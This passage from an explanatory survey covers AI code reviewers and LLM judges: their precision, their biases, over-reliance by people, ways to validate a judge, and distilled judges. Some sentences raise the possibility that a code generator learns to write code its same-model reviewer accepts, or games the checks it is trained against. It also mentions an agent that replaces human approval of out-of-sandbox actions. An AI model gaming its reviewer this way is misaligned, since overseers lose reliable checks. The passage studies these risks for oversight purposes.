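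Commercial code reviewers differ in the same way. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) converts human review comments into tests, gives a tool's review to a coding agent, and checks whether the agent's revised code passes. Claude Code wrote 7.3 comments per proposed change, and the code revised from its reviews passed 32.1% of the tests, while OpenAI's Codex wrote 1.8 comments and reached 20.1%. Writing more comments is not enough by itself, since Devin, another coding agent, also wrote 7.3 but reached only 24.8%.

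False alarms do the most damage when nobody filters them. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model drafted solutions to 116 programming problems and a second reviewed them without running the code. When GPT-5.5 wrote the drafts and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When Claude wrote the drafts and GPT-5.5 reviewed them, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, a net loss of ten correct programs, because reviews replaced working drafts with broken ones. A stronger generator produces fewer faulty drafts to fix and more working ones to break, so a critic has to become more precise as the generator improves.

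### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

CriticGPT read a short answer in isolation. The Codex code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 checks pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. It can read the whole repository and run code.

Earlier tools mostly received only the changed lines. Suppose a change makes a search function return nothing, instead of an empty list, when it finds no match. The new lines look reasonable, but a function in another file still counts the items in the result and will now crash. A reviewer that can open the other file has a chance of noticing this. Missing context also causes false alarms, such as when a reviewer reports that a function doesn't check its input, but the code that calls it already does.

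OpenAI had experienced engineers assess review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training for review improved the results again. These gains are better than those from a larger $\lambda$, which reduces one type of error but increases the other.

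The reviewer still has to decide which findings to report. OpenAI's rule, given earlier as $pS - V - (1-p)F$, implies that a comment is worth making when

$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, $S$ the loss it prevents, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the harm from a false alarm. The table applies this to four invented cases, with all costs in minutes.

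| Case | $S$ | $V$ | $F$ | Report if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in a login service | 600 | 5 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Bug in a personal research notebook | 20 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Spelling mistake in that notebook | 2 | 5 | 10 | Never worth reporting |
| Obscure bug that takes an hour to check | 60 | 60 | 10 | 100% |

No single threshold suits every project, so OpenAI lets developers adjust the reviewer with written instructions. The third row shows why even a correct comment can be a nuisance. The last row is also plausible. In a talk about the system, Trębacz described dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour of digging that the reviewer had been right. Developers can check a critique much faster if it includes an input that triggers the bug, so less certain findings become worth reporting.

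Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. An author may agree with a comment but decide that the problem can wait, so the remaining comments weren't all false alarms. A change also doesn't prove that there was a bug.

The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code, and its performance on that code fell faster when it had less computation. Codex's mistakes may be harder to see. But the generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may also miss the same mistakes, or the generator may learn to write code that its reviewer accepts. Trębacz and colleagues considered the reviewer "similarly effective" on both kinds of code and acknowledged that they had no clean way to measure this. The seven-point gap deserves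 attention because people are least likely to have read Codex's code closely, though the figures don't suggest a collapse in the reviewer's performance.

OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the checks it uses to train the code generator. Those checks can use extra information, such as the exact task requirements, while the deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. False alarms during training also don't interrupt anyone. If the same checker did both jobs, the generator might learn to write overcautious or stilted code to pass its checks, and the checker would become less useful to people who read its reviews.

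### What developers do with the comments

Anthropic released a similar product in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank what is left. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, and a person still has to approve the change. Before Anthropic adopted the system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, compared with 54% now.

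Three other studies used public GitHub projects. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted how often people had marked an AI reviewer's comment as resolved, across 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) classified developers' replies to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) applied the strictest test, checking whether a reviewer's suggested code ended up in the project.

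| Source | Reviewer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic's own | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor, Codex | Comments marked as resolved | 72.9%, 67.2%, 54.8% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's own | Comments that led to a code change | 52.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | Comments accepted, among those with a reply | 36.4% |
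| Zhong and colleagues | 16 AI reviewers | Suggested code adopted | 16.6% (human reviewers: 56.5%) |

These numbers are hard to compare, and none of them measures precision. Anthropic's figure is a lower limit on its error rate because an engineer who ignores a bad comment doesn't mark it as incorrect. Developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, or accept a comment and leave it unresolved, as they did in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. Only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments received a reply, and developers may be more inclined to reply when they object. Zhong and colleagues miss cases where a developer fixed the problem in a different way.

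The comparison with human reviewers is more informative because Zhong and colleagues applied the same test to both, and the difference is large. Courtesy or authority may explain some of the difference, since a colleague is harder to ignore than a program. But the replies to CodeRabbit suggest that accuracy matters too. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to. Among comments that reported functional defects, they dismissed 35.8% as invalid.

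Lin and colleagues then trained small language models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76%, compared with 64% for large models that they only prompted. Such a filter could remove many bad comments before anyone reads them, but it would also remove some good ones.

### Bugs that human reviewers let through

Developers' reactions can't show what a reviewer missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures this using 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people had found the other half later. The AI reviewer saw the project as it was at the time of the pull request and was not told that there was a bug.

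The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. For bugs that human reviewers had missed, Opus 5's rate was 64.2%, which is the best available estimate of what a current AI reviewer could add to human checking.

Yang and colleagues also report that people and the AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but no such team was tested. The figure adds the 50% of bugs that people caught, a share set by the benchmark's design, to the 64.2% of the other half that the AI caught. It therefore assumes that people would still catch the same bugs with the AI there and would act on every correct comment. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms.

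Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 further bugs from two large private code bases at one company. In the public projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the private ones. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Knowledge of the company's own systems, which models can't have learned from public code, probably matters too.

Yang and colleagues' cheapest improvement was to tell the model to look for more problems first and then rank them by severity, an approach similar to Force Sampling Beam Search. This raised performance by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents raised performance by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

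Human reviewers were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the models were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. But reading an AI review may not help people find more severe bugs. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews had drawn their attention to the issues the AI mentioned.

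### Over-reliance

A reviewer that is usually right can make people less careful. Trębacz said in her talk that some developers had already begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe to release. OpenAI has seen fewer changes that need a bug fix afterwards, so the reviewer seems to have prevented more harm than this habit has caused. But a company-wide trend can hide a rare, serious bug in code that everyone assumed someone else had checked. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) goes further and describes a separate agent that replaces the user's approval when a coding agent tries to act outside its restricted environment.

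Outside code, people also often accept a model's wrong suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions where the suggestion was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. Wrong suggestions therefore did no measurable harm on average, but people contributed little on the questions the model got wrong.

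How an assistant presents its findings affects how accurately people check. Jain and colleagues had people check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from a model that searched the web. They tested several versions of this help on 280 sentences about which the model was unsure. When people saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right and significantly worse if it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

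A critique is closer to the riskier version because it states a conclusion and argues for it, but a critique of code can also include evidence. A programmer can run a specific case, such as "1, 2, 3, 4 returns 3", instead of trusting the general claim "This fails on lists of even length". If the result carries over to code, critics should give the failing example first.

Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict where its confidence was high and had people use the evidence to decide the 280 uncertain cases. This combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. But in a later round, after the same pool of people had gained practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

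Assistance can also improve human checking even when reviewers over-rely on it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking court cases in which the defendant has not responded. Reviewers with the assistant generally did better than unaided reviewers or the assistant alone. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

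## Prompting a stronger model to judge

A developer who can't pay for thousands of human critiques can prompt an existing model to judge outputs instead of training a critic. With different instructions, the same model can judge a summary, a function or a travel plan. But prompting still requires much of the annotation work that training would, in other forms. People write criteria, reference answers or examples for the prompt, and they label a sample of outputs to check the model's judgments.

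### What goes into the prompt

This prompt would set up a pairwise judge for the two median functions from the first section:

```
Decide which of two answers to a programming question is better.
Judge them first on whether they give correct results for every valid input, then on readability.
Ignore the order and length of the answers.
```

Question: Write a Python function that returns the median of a list.
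Answer 1: {first answer}
Answer 2: {second answer}
Reference answer (optional): {a known good answer}

Explain your reasoning in a few sentences.
Then finish with exactly one of [1], [2] or [tie].
```

A program fills in the braces, sends the text to the model and reads the bracketed verdict at the end of the reply. For a pointwise judge, the developer removes one answer and asks for a score. The criteria specify what "better" means, which the prompt would otherwise leave open. The third line resembles an instruction in a judge prompt printed in *TrustJudge* (2025). That prompt also includes a warning against favouring assistants by name. The explanation comes before the verdict because a language model writes one word at a time, so reasoning written after the verdict could not change it.

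Early judges made far fewer grading errors when they reasoned first or had a reference answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut these failures to six, but it often copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. The failures fell to three when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and was then given that solution as a reference.

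### GPT-4 against human voters in 2023

The same paper established prompting as a serious alternative to human evaluation. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and maths. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. More votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and chose the reply they preferred.

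On the first part of the MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time, while the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. It agreed with 87% of the Chatbot Arena votes. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, which made up more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench. With those cases included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

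A judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other without being better than all of them. Under the assumptions used earlier for raters of critiques, 81% agreement between voters implies that each picks the better answer about 89% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a random voter 89% of the time, more often than two voters agree with each other, because only the voter could be wrong. GPT-4's agreement with voters, 85%, is between 81% and 89%.

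The choice of models also raised the average agreement. The six ranged from LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, to GPT-4, so many comparisons were easy. GPT-4 agreed with people close to 100% of the time for the most unequal pairs but only about 70% for the closest. A developer comparing two versions of the same product will probably see agreement nearer 70%.

### The picture in 2025 and 2026

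Later tests on many more tasks show that results depend heavily on the task. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. A model could stand in for a typical human annotator in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The share rose to 47% when each judge used the best of five prompting techniques for it. That figure is somewhat optimistic, since a developer wouldn't know which technique was best without labels to test them on.

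Prompted judges do better on questions with right answers than on matters of taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared a group of prompted models, including OpenAI's o3, with a trained reward model of eight billion parameters. The group scored higher on JudgeBench and on another test of correctness. The reward model scored higher on most of the other benchmarks, which involve more subjective judgments, and got 97.8 to the group's 93.9 on RewardBench.

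Professional work can also be difficult for models to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a model graded answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and its grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. This is one exam with 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026, but it is a reason not to assume that MT-Bench's 85% applies to expert work.

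### Position bias and length bias

Position bias, described in the first section, is the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). To measure it, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each first-part question twice to get two answers of similar quality, then had a judge compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, but some of this was a preference for the label "Assistant A", since its consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants. The test overstates how much position bias affects ordinary use, because the answers were so alike that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart.

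The figures are old, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) still lists the bias among the systematic errors of judges, along with sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

Developers can also correct for position bias by judging each pair in both orders and counting mismatched verdicts as ties, though this doubles the cost. If the judge gives graded preferences, averaging the two scores keeps more information. On a scale from −2 to +2, for example, if the judge prefers answer 1 by two points in one order and is neutral in the other, the average favours answer 1 by one point. In large experiments, judging each pair once in random order is cheaper, and the bias cancels out across many pairs, though individual verdicts remain unreliable. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, the share of pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both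 orders rose from 65% to 77.5%, but the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

Length bias is a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and had GPT-4 reword each list, then put the reworded copy before the original. A list of five items became a list of ten with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time (two answers out of 23). With so few answers, the test can distinguish very poor judges from decent ones but can't measure the rate precisely.

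Length is harder to correct for than position because the order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality, whereas a longer answer may be more complete. Telling the judge to ignore length is easy but may not work. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval instead estimates how much the difference in length affects the judge's preferences, then calculates the result expected if both answers were equally long. This helps when ranking whole models, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

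### Eight cheap scores instead of one expensive score

A judge's score also varies from one run to the next. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested simple remedies on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues in which each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. The judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, and was counted as correct on a question only if it scored the right answer above the other three.

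The researchers averaged eight scores for each answer and gave the judge a one-sentence criterion suited to the type of question. For maths, the criterion is valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Costs in the table are relative to a single round of scoring with GPT-5.4.

| Judge | Scores per answer | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
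| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | No | 84.8% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |

The best result, 85.8%, came from a small, cheap model. Most of the improvement comes from scoring each answer several times and averaging the scores. Suppose that both median functions get 8 out of 10 on the first run. Over eight runs, the buggy one might average 7.75 and the correct one 8.25, which breaks the tie. GPT-5.4's scores tied for first place on 20.4% of questions with one score per answer and on 4.5% with eight. Ties counted as errors, so some of the gain comes from this rule, and a judge that broke ties by guessing would have started from a higher baseline. About 70% of the gain came from the first three scores.

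The added criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on maths from 61.2% to 73.2% with a single score, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight scores. There were only 183 maths questions, and the margins of error are around six points, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. A criterion that helps one judge can evidently harm another, so developers need to test it again when they change models.

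Lail and Markham give cost ratios instead of a price per judgment, but their figures allow an estimate. The texts average about 576 tokens. If this is the length of a typical input, it costs \$0.00144 at GPT-5.4's price of \$2.50 per million tokens. The provider charges for the input once and for each of the eight replies, and eight scores cost five times as much as one. If $x$ is the cost of one reply, then

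$$0.00144 + 8x = 5\,(0.00144 + x),$$

which gives $x = 0.00192$. A single score from GPT-5.4 therefore costs about a third of a cent, and eight scores from Haiku with the criterion cost just under half a cent. Judging a thousand questions with four answers each would cost about $17. For comparison, 50 minutes of a contractor's time, the median for a critique in OpenAI's code project, would cost about $42 at the rate assumed earlier.

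Lail and Markham turned off the models' extended reasoning to isolate the effects of the prompt and of averaging. A judge that reasons at length may get much of the same benefit from one more expensive call, but they did not test this.

### People still write the criteria

A sentence per category takes little effort to write, but many tasks need more. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. A judge model checks which criteria a reply meets and adds up their points. The judge can then grade any number of models on these conversations without a doctor, but someone with medical training must write new criteria for each new conversation.

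*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that Netflix uses for a narrower task. They check short texts that tell viewers why a title might suit them, usually by comparing it with something they have watched. Netflix's writing experts defined three criteria that every text must meet and wrote guidelines for human raters, which became the first version of the judges' rubrics. People then labelled about 900 texts as pass or fail and wrote a reason for each failure.

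Netflix uses these labels to improve the wording of the rubric instead of a model's weights. The judge grades the labelled texts, and a second model rewrites the rubric to address wrong verdicts and correct rejections made for the wrong reason. The reasons matter because Netflix sends them to the generator as instructions for a rewrite. If the judge rejects a misleading text for being dull, the generator may make it livelier without correcting what is misleading.

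Kong and colleagues compared this method with one that used only the pass and fail labels. On one criterion, labels alone did not improve on the original rubric, while using the reasons caught more of the bad texts. On another, the original rubric was already so good that neither method helped. Written reasons are therefore worth collecting when the first rubric leaves room for improvement, much as critiques were useful in addition to preference labels in EnGRICH.

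### Reference answers

For questions with a definite answer, giving the judge a correct reference answer can help more than giving it better instructions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and found that 15 of the reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that relies on it will reject every correct answer.

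The team corrected these references and had experts write 160 new questions on business and finance, with answers. Three analysts then labelled each of 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well judges matched these labels using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree 90% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.8. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa when it chose between a correct and an incorrect response.

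| Reference in the prompt | All questions | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written answer | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own references seemed to help overall, but only because it could answer most of the questions. On the questions it got wrong, its kappa was low with or without its own answer, and human references raised it to 0.80. The overall average obscures the low kappa on these questions, where a developer most needs a judge. These results qualify the earlier finding by Zheng and colleagues that showing GPT-4 its own solutions reduced its grading failures. Human references also reduced the judges' tendency to overrate their own answers.

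A good reference can partly make up for a weak judge. When grading single responses, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. In pairwise grading, GPT-4o scored higher (0.64 to 0.56), so the paper's claim that the weaker judge does better holds only for single responses.

Each of the new questions took about an hour to create, or 160 hours in total. One reference serves for every model that answers the question, so annotation time doesn't grow with the number of outputs. People may not have to write the references themselves. When Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o answers that humans had confirmed as correct, the judges did not do significantly worse than with human-written references. Confirming an answer is usually quicker than writing one, but it requires the same expertise, and careless checking is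 dangerous because judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none.

### Human annotations inside the prompt

Some questions have no reference answer because the right decision depends on social norms. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that write messages for a user after reading their emails, calendar and files. An assistant asked to tell a colleague that the user will be away might mention a hospital appointment. Whether this is a leak depends on who the colleague is and what people consider private.

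Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of responses. Annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something useful, chose the better response and explained their choice. The researchers then included these annotations in the judge's prompt as guidance for assessing a new response to the same scenario.

Agreement among four frontier judges rose when they were given the annotations, from an average kappa of 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions. Judges given the same annotations will tend to agree even if the annotations are wrong, so this doesn't prove that they became more accurate. A smaller test compared the judges' answers with labels that the researchers had carefully assigned to 60 responses. Without annotations, the average kappa for leaks was 0.45. It rose to 0.54 when the judge was given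 annotations of the other response in the pair, and to 0.59 when it was also given annotations of the response it was judging.

The 0.54 better reflects practical use, because a new response has no annotations of its own. The majority vote of the paid annotators reached 0.62, so the judges got closer to human performance without matching it. The method needs at least two people to annotate each scenario, and their notes apply only to that scenario. It therefore suits a fixed set of test or training scenarios that a developer will use many times, but it can't help with a request that nobody has seen before.

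### Testing whether the judge can replace an annotator

Someone has to compare the judge's verdicts with people's, however the developer writes the prompt. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge is good enough, because disagreement among people limits the accuracy it can reach, and that limit differs from task to task.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a decision rule that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares both that annotator and the judge with the remaining annotators.

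Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem each label 100 summaries as acceptable or unacceptable, and the judge labels the same ones. To test the judge against Ana, we set her labels aside and treat Ben and Cem as the standard. If both of them accept a summary, the judge accepts it and Ana doesn't, the judge is closer. If the judge and Ana give the same label, they are level. Repeating this for Ben and Cem might give these invented results:

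| Person left out | Judge closer | Person closer | Level | Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25 | 15 | 60 | +10 |
| Ben | 16 | 26 | 58 | −10 |
| Cem | 23 | 15 | 62 | +8 |

Since a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test lets it be slightly worse. The allowance is ten percentage points for crowd workers and twenty for experts, who cost more. The judge passes against an annotator if the data rule out a shortfall as large as the allowance. With 100 summaries, the judge's lead over an annotator has a standard error of about six points, so after a correction for running three tests, the judge has to be a few points ahead in the sample to pass with the ten-point allowance. It passes against Ana and Cem and fails against Ben. The test accepts it as a replacement because it passes against at least half of the annotators.

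Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed the test with some prompting technique. But the test requires the same people to label every example, which is often impossible. Crowd workers may stop after a few items, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. Eleven of the 20 datasets in ALTRA-TEST don't meet this requirement.

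Omar and colleagues test a judge by replacing individual human labels rather than whole annotators. They randomly sample examples and several human labels for each, then swap one label per example for the judge's. They compare agreement among the labels before and after the swap, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human labels score 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the mixed labels must score at least 0.56. If the human labels score 0.90, the mixed labels must score at least 0.89. They repeat this with many random samples, and the judge passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

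The limit adjusts to the difficulty of the task, while the older test has a fixed allowance for each type of annotator. About 100 examples are often enough. In simulations where the researchers knew whether the judge was better or worse than the people, the new test made more correct decisions. But both tests measure whether a judge preserves what people agree on. If all three annotators miss the bug in the median function, a judge that spots it scores lower. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little shared opinion to preserve.

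### Reviewing only what the judge flags

Labelling even 100 examples takes a long time when each one is a long record of an agent's work. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of about two hours to annotate one agent's attempt at a typical software task. To reduce the work, they first had three judge setups check every step that an agent had taken in a customer service or data science task and write a critique wherever they found an error. Three data scientists then reviewed only the flagged steps, marking each one as "spot on", right place but poor reasoning, or "should not have flagged".

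A customer service record took about 20 minutes to review and a data science record about 30. That is roughly 80 hours for the 225 records in the dataset, not counting 15 records that all three people reviewed to check their agreement. At two hours each, 225 records would have taken 450 hours, but the two-hour estimate comes from a different and probably harder set of tasks. Most of the time was saved by reading less of each record. Skipping unflagged records saved comparatively little time because the judges flagged at least one step in about four out of five of the records that the tasks could have produced.

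The strongest judge found a real error in about 88% of the places it flagged, and its explanation was also right in about 65%. Nearly a quarter of its flags therefore marked a real error but explained it wrongly, which a developer who checked only the location would miss.

Both numbers measure precision. The design can't measure recall, because nobody searched the unflagged steps for errors. If an agent makes ten mistakes and a judge flags only the two most obvious, the judge scores 100%. A more thorough judge that finds eight and raises two false alarms scores 80%, so choosing a judge by precision would favour the worse one. Errors that one judge flagged and another missed provide a partial check on recall, but errors that all three missed don't appear in the data. To estimate how many there are, people would have to read a random sample of complete records, including some with no flags.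 This is slow, but they would only have to do it for the sample, not the whole dataset.

### Weekly re-grading at Netflix

A judge that was accurate on last month's outputs may not be accurate on this month's. Netflix's catalogue keeps changing, so during its experiments the company drew about 300 recommendation texts each week for people to grade again. The sample included both texts the judge had rejected and texts it had passed, so Netflix could measure false alarms and missed faults. It also favoured newer titles, where problems were most likely to appear first.

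At least three people graded each text, and the majority label counted as correct. An alert is triggered if the judge's score falls more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. For example, if three raters match the majority on 96%, 92% and 88% of the bad texts, their average is 92%, the standard deviation is 4 points and the judge needs at least 84%. With raters at 95%, 85% and 75%, it needs only 65%. Kong and colleagues intended this, so that the judge wouldn't be penalized in weeks when the texts were hard to grade. But unclear guidelines also make raters disagree, so the alert becomes less sensitive when the guidelines need work.

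The weekly sample requires at least 900 human ratings. At a guess of two minutes each, they take 30 hours and cost $1,500 at the rate assumed earlier. Running the models that write and judge hundreds of thousands of texts costs a few thousand dollars a week, so human checking may be a substantial part of the total cost even at this scale.

During a five-week trial with tens of millions of viewers, the judge never triggered an alert. People reading the samples still found problems that the scores did not reveal. Some texts compared two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural settings, and others met every criterion yet read oddly. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writers revise the guidelines, and the company retunes the judges to match.

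## Training a smaller judge on a stronger model's verdicts

A developer who needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts can get some of them from a stronger model and fine-tune a smaller model on those to produce the rest. Researchers call this distillation. The smaller model, or student, can run on the developer's own machines.

### Price, privacy and a judge that stays the same

The price argument for training a small judge was strongest in 2023. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) estimated that having GPT-4 grade 16 models on 1,000 questions would cost over $2,000, or about 12 cents a judgment. A small judge is much cheaper to run, especially if it gives no explanations. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) timed a seven-billion-parameter judge on 5,000 pairs of answers. On eight GPUs, the judge took three minutes to give scores alone and 50 minutes to give reasons as well. At an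 assumed $2 an hour for each GPU, that comes to $0.80 and about $13.

Strong models have become far cheaper since then. One GPT-5.4 score costs about a third of a cent by the earlier estimate, so 5,000 would cost about $17. That is hardly more than the small judge costs when it also gives reasons, though the small judge's figure reflects 2023 hardware and software. Zhu and colleagues also spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments to train their judge, so a developer who needed only 50,000 judgments could have bought them from GPT-4 for about $2,000.

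Privacy is a more lasting reason to train a smaller judge. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *PandaLM* that using a provider's model means sending the provider the text to be judged. A hospital may not be allowed to do that with patients' messages.

A provider can also update its model, which may change the scores of an unchanged generator. Kim and colleagues compared the scores that GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions gave to answers to MT-Bench questions. The June version's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with its own scores from another set of runs, but only 0.86 with the March version's. A developer who keeps a small judge's weights unchanged avoids variation between versions, and can remove variation between runs by fixing the random seed.

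These advantages matter most when someone has to repeat the same comparison many times. Wang, Yu and colleagues used their judge, PandaLM, to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, for five open models. Human experts then compared these models' answers to 170 instructions with answers from models trained on a standard recipe. On average, they preferred the answers from the models tuned with PandaLM on about 80 instructions and those from the standard models on about 25.

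### From questions to a trained judge

JudgeLM's training data began with 105,000 questions from public collections. Zhu and colleagues gathered answers from 11 open models and randomly chose two for each question. Using many models makes it harder for the smaller judge to rely on one model's habits instead of learning what makes an answer good. GPT-4 then scored both answers and explained its scores, once with a reference answer and once without. Adding the reference changed its scores in most cases.

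The next step is to filter the teacher's verdicts. PandaLM's teacher was GPT-3.5, which often gave a different verdict when the answers swapped places. Wang, Yu and colleagues discarded the pairs where this happened, along with invalid replies, and had 300,000 examples left. This filtering removes many mistakes, but probably also many close calls, so the student may train on easier pairs than it will judge in use.

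Zhu and colleagues dealt with position bias differently, by adding a copy of each training example with the answers and their scores swapped. In a test with 3,500 examples, the student gave the same verdict in both orders on 78.9% of pairs, up from 73.5% without the swapped copies. Its agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed.

Finally, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's scores and reasons by supervised fine-tuning. Part of what it learns is the output format. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna-13B, one of Zhu and colleagues' base models, failed to give a pair of scores on 77% of the test questions, whereas the fine-tuned judges always gave one. The student can also overfit to a format. A judge trained without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 75.9% of the time, but only 73.1% of the time when it was given a reference. Leaving the reference out of a random share of the training examples produced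 a judge that could work with or without one.

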